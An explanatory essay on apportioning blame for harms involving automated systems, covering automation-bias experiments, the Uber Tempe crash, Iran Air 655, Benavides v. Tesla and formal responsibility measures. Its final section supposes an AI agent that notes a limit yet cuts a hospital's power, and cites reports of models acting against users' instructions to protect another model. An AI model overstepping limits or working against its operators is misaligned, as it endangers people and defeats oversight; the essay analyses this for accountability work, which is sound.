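A reviewer with plenty of time may still accept whatever the machine recommends. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile, and did five practice rounds before ten real ones. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described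 it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was correct.

Participants switched in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. Their reliance on the AI rose and then fell as their knowledge and experience of AI increased. The predicted rate of switching was 20% for people with the least, peaked at 25% in the middle of the range, and dropped to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If the pattern also holds for soldiers, a brief introduction to AI could make them more likely to defer to it.

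Switching measures reliance, though, not necessarily bias. Some of the advice was correct, and the participants had good reason to doubt themselves, since they averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture could settle the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds and civilians in 9.0%, counting rounds in which the AI was right. After adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimate that cadets followed the advice in 8.3% of the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and civilians in 18.2%.

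The cadets also paid more attention to evidence about the adviser. They switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, whereas the matched civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Both results suggest that training helps, but the study can't establish this because the groups differed in other ways. The civilians took part in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people. The cadets were also much better at the task (77% correct in practice, against 52%), and they may have differed from the civilians before they reached West Point.

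Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. They caution that this measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The figure probably also exaggerates distrust because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant's correct first answer, so there was no advice to reject. Each participant had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, which implies about 1,560 civilian rounds and 524 cadet rounds with any AI advice, right or wrong. The study's totals for this measure are 1,592 and 516, close to the number expected for all such rounds.

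People can die when operators distrust an automated system. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. In 2003 the opposite error, trusting the system too much, contributed to two accidents with Patriot missile batteries that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to a fault in the automated identification system and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

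None of the participants in these experiments believed that anyone would die if they were wrong, and no commander was waiting for their answer. The design also could not measure errors of omission, in which people miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm. An earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. People may therefore supervise a better system less well, which would make its few remaining errors harder to catch.

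An approver's failure to notice an error is therefore partly predictable, and the people who design the review can plan for it. Kahn and colleagues argue that if an army's standing orders tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote the orders, and the operator who obeyed them is not showing automation bias.

### How a signature can mislead

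A signature can protect the people who set up the process. Cigna's lawyers used the doctors' involvement to argue that the company had kept its promise of medical review, although executives had designed a process that made such review unnecessary. A government could similarly point to the officer who approved a strike as proof that humans remained in control, without mentioning who had set the pace. The officer might say that he relied on the machine, and an inquiry that accepted both explanations would find nobody at fault.

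People can also put too much blame on the person who signed off. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. She argues that people often assign responsibility to a human who had only limited control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but a *moral crumple zone* protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (quoted in *Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper columnist's commentary on her work). Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. An indicator light had led them to believe that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

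Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes cases where a human operator is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. She developed the idea from a handful of cases, which don't show how often this happens. It is a useful warning, but an operator who did have control can also use it as an excuse, so an investigator has to check how much control the operator really had.

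### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash.

The car was travelling at 45 miles per hour when its sensors detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the system identified a bicycle moving into the car's path, but it was too late to stop safely. Uber had designed the system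 not to brake hard if braking could only soften a collision, and relied on the operator to intervene. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

Police concluded the operator had been watching a television talent show. She has said she was only listening to it and checking work messages on another phone. The NTSB found that her distraction was the probable cause of the crash, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. At that speed, the car covers more than 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, and an alert driver could normally stop it within about 60 metres.

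The NTSB also named several failures by Uber as contributing causes. The company had not properly assessed the risks of its tests, supervised its operators, or dealt with their tendency to stop paying attention when the automation seemed to work. It had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber had cut the number of test drivers in each car from two to one five months earlier. The NTSB also mentioned Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of such tests.

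Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB published its report, an Arizona county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Another county's prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

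This resembles a moral crumple zone, since the only person convicted was the one nearest to the crash. But Vasquez had far more control than the dam engineer. She could see the road, knew how to drive, and had a brake pedal she could press without anyone's permission. She also had time to brake, if she had been watching. She met all five conditions for a real decision, so it would be wrong to treat her only as a scapegoat.

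She lacked sustained attention, which *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* would count as a failure of self-control. The NTSB calls prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". People find it very hard to watch a machine for hours when they rarely have to intervene, and Uber left one person to do this alone. The company could have expected some operator to look away eventually, even if it could not have known which one. The fact that Vasquez was the nearest human does not by itself make her conviction unjust. The stronger criticism is that prosecutors ruled out charges against the company before the safety investigation had finished.

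The NTSB named the operator's failure as the "probable cause" and Uber's failures as contributing factors, but that ranking was not a judgement about who deserved more blame. The board does not assign fault, and federal law prohibits the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

### How people divide blame between human and machine

Experiments suggest that the presence of a human affects how much the public blames the machine. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated counterparts when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues described fatal crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both did, participants reduced the machine's share of the blame. The researchers warn that juries may therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers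 to fix faulty systems. Both made mistakes in the Tempe crash, where the software misread Herzberg's path and Vasquez failed to step in.

Following a machine's advice can also protect a person. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a doctor receives a treatment recommendation from an AI system, accepts or rejects it, and the patient comes to harm. Participants judged the doctor more favourably if the treatment followed standard practice, and also if the doctor had followed the AI's advice.

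The two results are compatible because the driver and the doctor had different roles. The driver was supposed to correct the machine, so doing nothing counted as a failure, whereas the doctor was entitled to take advice, so accepting it looked reasonable. An officer who approves a target could fit either description, depending on whether people see the approval as a safeguard against the system's mistakes or as permission to rely on it. Lawyers for the officer and for the system's maker will argue for opposite descriptions. Training manuals and standing orders from before the strike are better evidence of the officer's role, especially if they include the number of refusals the army expected.

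## Dividing causation between the system, its operators and its makers

Investigators can't divide responsibility for a harm until they know who and what caused it. They usually start with the *but-for test*, under which a factor is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. In the invented flood, the false sensor reading and the engineer's click both pass the test. So does the supplier's silence, if the dam's managers would have replaced a sensor they knew to be faulty.

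The test works well here because the flood would not have happened if any one of these things had been missing. It fails when more than one cause would have been enough on its own.

### Where the but-for test fails

*Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, describes a candidate who wins an election by 11 votes to 0. If any one voter had switched sides, the candidate would still have won, so no single vote passes the but-for test, even though the votes together produced the victory. If eleven officers unanimously approve an unlawful strike under a rule that requires only a majority, each could argue that the strike would have been approved without their vote.

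The but-for test also fails when one cause produces the harm just before another would have. In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later if Suzy had not thrown, so the test implies that Suzy's throw did not cause the bottle to shatter. The same problem would arise if two automated guns protected a base and one killed a family in an approaching car a second before the other would have fired. The maker of the gun that fired should not escape responsibility because another company's gun was about to make the same mistake.

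### Causes that matter only if something else changes

Halpern and another computer scientist, Judea Pearl, proposed a definition of *actual causation* that deals with both examples. Roughly, a factor is a cause if the harm would have depended on it after some suitable change to the other circumstances. An investigator first lists the relevant events and how each depends on the others, and then checks three conditions:

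- The factor and the harm both occurred.
- The investigator can change some of the other circumstances so that the harm happens with the factor and does not happen without it. The harm must still follow from the factor when the investigator restores any of the steps between them to what actually happened.
- The factor contains nothing superfluous. "Suzy threw a rock and sneezed" is not a cause, because the sneeze made no difference.

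If a candidate wins an election 11–0, each of the eleven votes is a cause of the win. Had five of the voters chosen the other candidate, the result would have been 6–5, and any one of the remaining six could have reversed it by switching too. This is true whichever five voters switch, so it applies to every vote.

Suzy's throw is a cause because whether the bottle broke would have depended on it if Billy had not thrown. Billy's throw passes the same test with the roles reversed, but the second condition rules it out as a cause, though only if the investigator has recorded whether each rock hit the bottle. Billy's rock did not hit it. If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock still doesn't hit, the bottle survives, so his throw fails the condition. In a cruder model with only the two throws and the broken bottle, both throws count as causes. Investigators of the two guns would likewise need to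 know whose bullets hit the car, not just which guns were ready to fire.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this definition with the NESS test, which Porter and colleagues recommend. It also discusses a refinement that accounts for what is normal, because people are more willing to call an unusual event a cause. Both the rain and the director's twelve-second limit caused the invented flood, but a twelve-second safety review is more unusual than heavy rain at a dam. This helps explain why an inquiry would devote more of its report to the director.

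### Three reviewers and a score

Under the definition of actual causation, a voter in an 11–0 election is as much a cause as a voter in a 6–5 election. Chockler and Halpern think the first voter is less responsible, and they express the difference as a *degree of responsibility*:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + k)

A factor that is a cause scores 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make it decisive. In a 6–5 election, every winning vote is decisive, so k is 0 and each winning vote scores 1. In an 11–0 election, five other voters must switch before a vote becomes decisive, so each vote scores 1/6. In a 1,001–0 election, each vote scores 1/501. Anything that is not a cause scores 0.

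Suppose three officers review a strike that an AI system has recommended, and all three approve it. Their scores depend on the voting rule:

| Rule | Other changes needed (k) | Each officer's score |
|---|---|---|
| The strike needs all three approvals | 0 | 1 |
| The strike needs a majority | 1 | 1/2 |
| The strike needs only one approval | 2 | 1/3 |

If the strike required unanimous approval, any of the three officers could have stopped it alone. If it required only a majority and all three approved, one officer would have had to change sides before another's vote could change the outcome. If the majority vote had been 2–1, the two who approved would each score 1 and the dissenter would score 0.

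The scores total 3 under the first rule and 1.5 under the second. They are not shares of a fixed total, so one person's high score doesn't reduce anyone else's. The table also shows how an organisation could dilute individual responsibility. If it replaced the three officers with eleven and kept majority rule, a unanimous vote would give each officer only 1/6. If every officer had a veto, each would score 1 however many there were.

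Now suppose majority rule applies, and all three officers would have followed whatever the system recommended. A different recommendation would have changed all three votes, so the recommendation scores 1, while each officer still scores 1/2. Adding more officers who copy the system would lower each officer's score but not the recommendation's. An investigator therefore needs to know how the officers decided as well as how they voted.

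The scores also depend on which hypothetical scenarios an investigator accepts as realistic. Suzy scores 1 if the investigator may suppose that Billy threw his rock and missed. If Billy's perfect aim rules that out, the investigator has to suppose that he didn't throw, which counts as a change and lowers Suzy's score to 1/2.

### Adding what people knew

The degree of responsibility depends on the facts, not on what anyone believed. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate *degree of blame*. It is the average degree of responsibility across all the situations a person thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely the person thought each one was.

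They illustrate it with a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One has live bullets and the others have blanks, but none of them knows who has the live ones. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But each thought he had a one in ten chance of firing the fatal shot, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

The degree of blame can change completely if an investigator considers what someone should have believed. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had never heard of this side effect, the degree of blame is 0. But if the medical literature documents it well, a lawyer can argue for using the beliefs of a doctor who had read that literature and checked the patient's blood pressure, and then the degree of blame is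 high. The same choice arises with the officer who approved the Minab strike. If he was certain that the building was military, his degree of blame is 0 on his actual beliefs, but close to 1 on the beliefs he would have had after looking at recent images. Choosing which set of beliefs to use means deciding the legal question of whether negligence is enough, which the calculation can't settle.

Sometimes only statistics are available to judge whether a factor made a difference in a particular case. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, spraying a cornfield raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. If a neighbour catches a cold, the chance that the spraying was responsible is 10 in 30, or one third. If the cold costs him $300, this suggests damages of $100.

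An inquiry could apply this reasoning to a targeting system. Suppose 2% of an army's strikes hit the wrong building before it adopted the system, and 3% do so afterwards. By the same calculation, the inquiry would attribute one third of the later wrong strikes to the system, assuming that the system only adds errors. If the system also prevented every mistake that analysts used to make, it would have caused all of the later wrong strikes. One third is therefore the minimum, and overall error rates can't show how much higher the true share is.

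### How much the human adds

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, the engineers Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer (2018) measure human responsibility by how much of an operator's behaviour the machine's output determines. They base the measure on *entropy*, information theory's way of quantifying uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event whose outcome is certain has an entropy of zero.

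Let X be the system's recommendation and Y the operator's action. H(Y) is the uncertainty about what the operator will do. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who already knows the recommendation. The human's share of responsibility is:

H(Y|X) ÷ H(Y)

An operator who always follows the system scores 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the action. One who ignores the system scores 1.

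Suppose a system recommends "strike" in half of all cases and "hold" in the other half, and the operator follows it 95% of the time in both. The operator also strikes in half of all cases, so H(Y) is one bit. The remaining uncertainty is:

H(Y|X) = −(0.95 × log₂ 0.95) − (0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits

The score is therefore about 0.29. It is higher than the 5% rate of disagreement because an observer can't tell in advance which recommendations the operator will reject.

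A high score doesn't show good judgement. An operator who rejects 5% of recommendations because she has spotted mistakes in them scores 0.29, and so does one who rejects a recommendation whenever he rolls a one on a twenty-sided die. The calculation uses only how often each combination of recommendation and action occurs, not whether the recommendations were right or why the operator rejected them. An operator who always did the opposite of what the system recommended would score 0, since the recommendation would still determine every action. A careful reviewer who checked every recommendation from a perfect system and agreed each time would also score 0, even though she would have caught an error.

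To get a meaningful result, investigators also have to include people whom the system left off its target list. Every name on a list like Lavender's carries the same recommendation, so if an investigator examined only the list, knowing the recommendation would not help to predict the operator's action. Even an officer who refused one name in a thousand would score 1.

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to an imaginary weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final choice to a human. They assume a rational operator who knows how accurate the system is and shares its designers' priorities. If the weapon is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, on a standard measure of detection ability, the operator's share falls below 20%. If it is more than three times as good, the operator's share is close to zero. In this model it doesn't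 matter whether the human is in the loop or on it, because the operator has the last word either way and the model ignores time pressure. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading and futile.

### Testing the measure on students

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two experiments at Tel Aviv University that tested whether people behave as the model predicts. In the first, 60 students played quality inspectors who had to accept or reject factory items. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped, so students couldn't be sure from length alone. A red or green square showed how an automated system had classified the item.

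Each student did 100 rounds with a system that was right 69% of the time and 100 with one that was right 87% of the time. The researchers made the task harder for half the students by increasing the overlap, so that their own ability to detect defects matched the weaker system's. The other students' ability matched the better system's.

In the second experiment, 30 students did the hard version of the task with two systems that were equally good at telling defective items from good ones. One was the better system from the first experiment. The other flagged items much more readily, so it caught nearly all the defects but also flagged 65% of the good items.

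| Students' ability | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Low | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| High | More accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Low (second experiment) | More accurate | 12% | 43% |
| Low (second experiment) | Same ability, but over-cautious | 73% | 85% |

Across the six conditions, the correlation between predicted and measured shares was 0.98, but this shows only that they rose and fell together, not that they were close in size. When students with low ability used the better system, their measured share was more than three times the prediction. Douer and Meyer found that these students overestimated themselves. In the first experiment, they would have detected defects better if they had ignored the rectangles and copied the system. Relying too little on a system is the opposite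 of automation bias, and it can increase a person's causal share while making their decisions worse.

The students' ratings of their own contributions closely followed their measured shares, and they judged another person in the same position much as they judged themselves. But they were deciding whether to accept factory items, with a small chance of a prize. They also got feedback after every round, whereas a targeting officer may never learn whether a particular recommendation was right.

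The score also averages over many decisions, so it may not describe the one under investigation. An operator with an average of 0.29 may have overruled the system in the case where people died. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applied the model to only one simple automated system and one type of failure, as a proof of concept. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), Douer and Meyer developed measures for a single past event. Chockler and Halpern's score also applies to single events, but it requires the investigator to know how each person would have acted if the others had behaved differently.

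### Iran Air 655: the recording and the crew's account

All these methods depend on knowing what the system showed and what people did with that information, and witnesses can be wrong about both. The crew of the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis system had recorded its data, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry could compare the crew's account with what their consoles had displayed.

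According to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the data tapes show an aircraft that took off from Bandar Abbas at 10.17, kept a roughly constant heading and climbed steadily. It continuously transmitted a "Mode III" identification signal, which both civilian and military aircraft use. The Vincennes crew reported a "Mode II" signal, which they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but Snopes notes that no console had shown one. Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that the crew also believed the airliner was descending at the speed of a fighter jet, possibly to attack. Captain Will Rogers ordered the launch of two missiles.

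The Pentagon's first public statements contained similar mistakes. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour, between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared this account with Fogarty's findings that the plane was at 10,000 feet and climbing, at 400 to 475 miles per hour, inside the corridor.

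If investigators had relied on the crew's memories, they might have concluded that Aegis had displayed false information, and its makers would have faced heavy blame. The recordings implicated the crew instead. Before the inquiry's official release, Time reported that the leaked findings blamed the operators and not the machine.

The system can still be a cause when its data are accurate. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced the Navy would modify the devices that display critical information about approaching targets. If a clearer display would have prevented the misreading, the existing display was a but-for cause of the deaths.

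Chockler and Halpern's score for Rogers's order is 1, because the ship would not have fired without it. To score the two false reports, an inquiry would also need to know what he would have done after hearing only one of them. If he would have fired only after hearing both that the plane was a fighter and that it was descending, each report scores 1. If either would have been enough, each scores 1/2. An inquiry couldn't determine this from the tapes, and Rogers himself might not have known.

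The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the crew had caused the disaster by mistake, but their superiors decided that none of them was at fault. Carlucci and Crowe said that the crew's mistakes did not result from negligence and that Iran bore a heavy responsibility for the deaths. The Navy disciplined no one, and the report's approval letters include an instruction to withdraw an administrative censure of one officer.

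This is consistent, since people under attack can make terrible mistakes without being negligent. But there are reasons for doubt. The American military was judging its own personnel. The crew of another American ship, the *Sides*, identified the aircraft as non-hostile only seconds before the *Vincennes* fired, though they may have been under less pressure. The crew of the *Vincennes* called the plane seven times on emergency frequencies, but never on the air traffic control frequencies that an airline pilot was most likely to answer.

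### Benavides v. Tesla: 67% and 33%

A civil jury may have to assign percentages to causes like these. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. Autopilot controls speed and keeps the car in its lane, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked car that Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside. The crash killed Benavides and severely injured Angulo.

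McGee settled with the victims' side, and the case against Tesla went to a federal jury in Miami. The plaintiffs' lawyer accepted that McGee had been negligent. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, he argued that Tesla was also at fault because Autopilot did not disengage as soon as a driver showed signs of distraction. The plaintiffs also blamed Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads. Tesla said the car was not defective and McGee alone was responsible.

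Tesla's advertising was part of the dispute. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the judge's pre-trial opinion mentioned a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". Tesla was describing nominal human control, but it later argued that the driver was solely to blame.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. CBT News lists Tesla's liability as $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages for the two to share. The total is about $243 million.

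If the plaintiffs were right about the facts, the crash needed both McGee's inattention and Tesla's failure to guard against it, so both parties would score 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. The percentages therefore express a judgement about whose conduct fell further short of what it should have been, rather than causal contribution as that measure defines it.

Tesla had the smaller share of fault but was the only party ordered to pay punitive damages, which made up more than four fifths of its bill. These damages depended on separate criteria. Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, quotes the jury's instructions, which defined gross negligence as conduct so reckless that it showed "conscious disregard or indifference" to people's lives, safety or rights. The jury also had to consider what Tesla knew about the danger, how serious its misconduct was, and its financial resources.

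Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to this outcome. The foundation, an advocacy group that supports Tesla's appeal, stresses that the jury held McGee primarily responsible and argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. If it is right about Tesla's conduct, the award should be reversed. But McGee's 67% share of the responsibility doesn't help the argument much, because a driver who looks away for a few seconds may contribute more to one crash than a carmaker that knowingly accepts a danger to many people over several years.

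Tesla first asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that references to its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled the jury (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

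Business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. Electrek reported that Florida's attorney general also filed one, with support from Alabama and Georgia. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), the three states want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

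### When a later act breaks the chain

Tesla's claim that McGee alone was responsible resembles a common legal defence, that somebody else's later act *broke the chain of causation*. Lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens*. The rule limits which causes the law holds people liable for, but the earlier factor is still a cause of the event. If a warning from the supplier would have saved the dam, the supplier's silence remains a but-for cause of the flood, whatever the engineer did afterwards.

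Courts in common-law countries are most likely to find that someone's later act broke the chain of causation if that person chose freely, knew the relevant facts and meant to cause the harm. They may also find a break if a later event was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have expected it. They are much less likely to find one if the later actor was misinformed or under pressure, or if the later act was the kind of danger the defendant had a duty to guard against. The details differ between countries, and between criminal and civil cases.

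The dam engineer's click does not break the chain of causation, because she had twelve seconds and a false reading, and the director and the supplier had created those conditions. It probably would if a colleague had told her that the sensor was faulty and she had opened the gates anyway to flood the town, because her deliberate crime would then come between the supplier's silence and the deaths. The case would be harder for a court if she had been told and had carelessly forgotten. Ordinary carelessness is usually foreseeable, so it seldom protects the people who made it dangerous from liability, but extreme carelessness sometimes does.

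A hacker who falsified the sensor reading would also have acted deliberately. The hacker's act would help excuse the director, who had no reason to expect it, but not a company that the dam's owner had hired to keep hackers out.

A system's makers or senior officers may argue that a human sign-off protects them because the approver made a fresh decision, which replaced their own contribution to the harm. This argument is strongest when the approver had effective control. It is weaker when control was nominal because the approver lacked time and information, since it is then hard to treat the approval as a free and informed choice.

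When a person overrides an AI system, its maker may still share responsibility for the harm that follows. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* summarises the NTSB's finding about a Tesla that crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Tesla's lawyers could argue that this was a later human act for which the company was not responsible. That argument would be weaker if the driver had pressed the wrong pedal and the car's design had made that mistake likely.

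The system's own decision is not a free human choice, so a defendant can't rely on it in the same way. The defendant would have to argue that nobody could reasonably have expected the system to act as it did.

### Why causal and moral shares differ

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between causation and blame with the example of a curious child who pokes a gun's trigger and kills his father. The child's degree of responsibility for the death is 1, but if he had no idea what would happen, his degree of blame is 0.

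Even their degree of blame leaves out a person's intentions and the available alternatives, so it is not a moral verdict. They point out that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. To decide whether dropping the bombs was wrong, one would also have to consider what else he could have done and what would have happened as a result.

Equal causal scores can therefore hide large moral differences. Suppose three officers decide by majority vote whether to launch a strike, and all three approve it. One knows that the target is a school, while the other two have good reason to think it is a barracks. Each approval scores 1/2, but the first officer has knowingly helped to kill children and the others may have done nothing wrong. Intention can matter even when an act has no effect. An officer who votes for a massacre but is outvoted scores 0, because no massacre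 follows, yet most people would condemn the vote.

Confusing causation with blame can also make investigators reluctant to discuss causes. Porter and colleagues cite guidance from NHS England, which runs the English health service. The guidance advises patient safety investigators not to use the word "cause" at all, because of its association with blame. Porter and colleagues reject this advice because investigators can't understand how harm happened without discussing its causes. A safety board that wants witnesses to speak openly would do better to say plainly that naming someone's action as a cause is not an accusation.

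Courts may also divide damages in a way that matches neither causal nor moral shares. Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Each person has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, so a fair share might be $50 each. Under *joint and several liability*, a common principle in American law, the owner can still recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money. She pays more than her share so that the owner, who did nothing wrong, doesn't bear the loss.

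## When the system departs from its instructions

An investigator who has shown that an AI system's action helped to cause the deaths still has to explain why the system acted that way, because the explanation determines whose conduct to examine next. Take the AI agent that cut off a hospital's electricity during a heatwave to keep a factory running. It could have done so for any of these reasons:

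- *It did what it was told.* The manager ordered it to take the hospital district's power. His own intentions are then in question.
- *It followed a badly stated instruction.* The manager told it to keep the plant running "by any means" and was thinking of diesel generators. He may have been careless, and so may whoever gave the agent access to the grid.
- *It malfunctioned.* The manager told it to buy surplus electricity, and a software fault made it count the hospital's supply as surplus. The inquiry moves to the people who built and maintained the software.
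- *It pursued something its operators did not want.* The manager told it to use only the plant's own generators. The agent noted this limit in its records, ran short of fuel, and took power from the grid anyway. The inquiry moves to the people who trained it, and to those who relied on a written limit when they could have blocked its access.

An investigator can often tell these causes apart by asking what change would have prevented the blackout. A clearer order would have prevented it if the instruction was badly stated, and a repair would have if the software was faulty. Neither would have helped if the agent was working normally and ignored a clear order. Investigators can also look at how the system responded to obstacles. An agent pursuing a result will usually try another route when one is blocked, whereas a faulty meter gives wrong readings whether or not they help the factory.

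An agent that breaks a limit to finish its assigned task also differs from one that has its own aim. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes cases in which a model "pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions", for example to protect another model. A model like this might work against its operators even when its task gives it no reason to.

Ruling out a malfunction doesn't prove that the agent pursued anything unwanted. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply an accident-analysis method from safety engineering to AI. They point out that every AI system involved might operate exactly as trained and still contribute to a disaster. If the factory's agent buys any power on offer, the grid's agent sells any power that nobody has reserved, and nobody has told either about the hospital,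 the investigator should look for the missing safeguard.

### What it would mean for an AI system to intend an outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) adapts Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of human intention to machines. It keeps the central idea, which is to suppose that an outcome was going to happen anyway and consider whether the agent would still have had a reason to act. If the factory would have had enough power anyway, the agent would have had no reason to divert any, so it intended to supply the factory. If the hospital would have lost power anyway, the agent would still have had a reason to divert the district's electricity, so the blackout was a side effect. Like the human version, this definition covers only direct intention.

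Ward and colleagues' definition also corrects a flaw in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. A program that recommends videos might score points for viewing time. Sometimes a viewer falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program its best possible score although it did nothing to cause this. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the program intends people to watch only when they fall asleep. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent can intend only outcomes that it causes, according to its own model of the world.

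Investigators can't easily read an AI system's model of the world, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test, in which the investigator guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. They apply it to two programs that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One program had trained on levels with the coin always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. The other had trained with coins in many places, and it stopped heading for the end once the coin was in front of it. Both would have seemed to be trying to get the coin on the original levels, so a good record in familiar conditions may not reveal what a system is pursuing.

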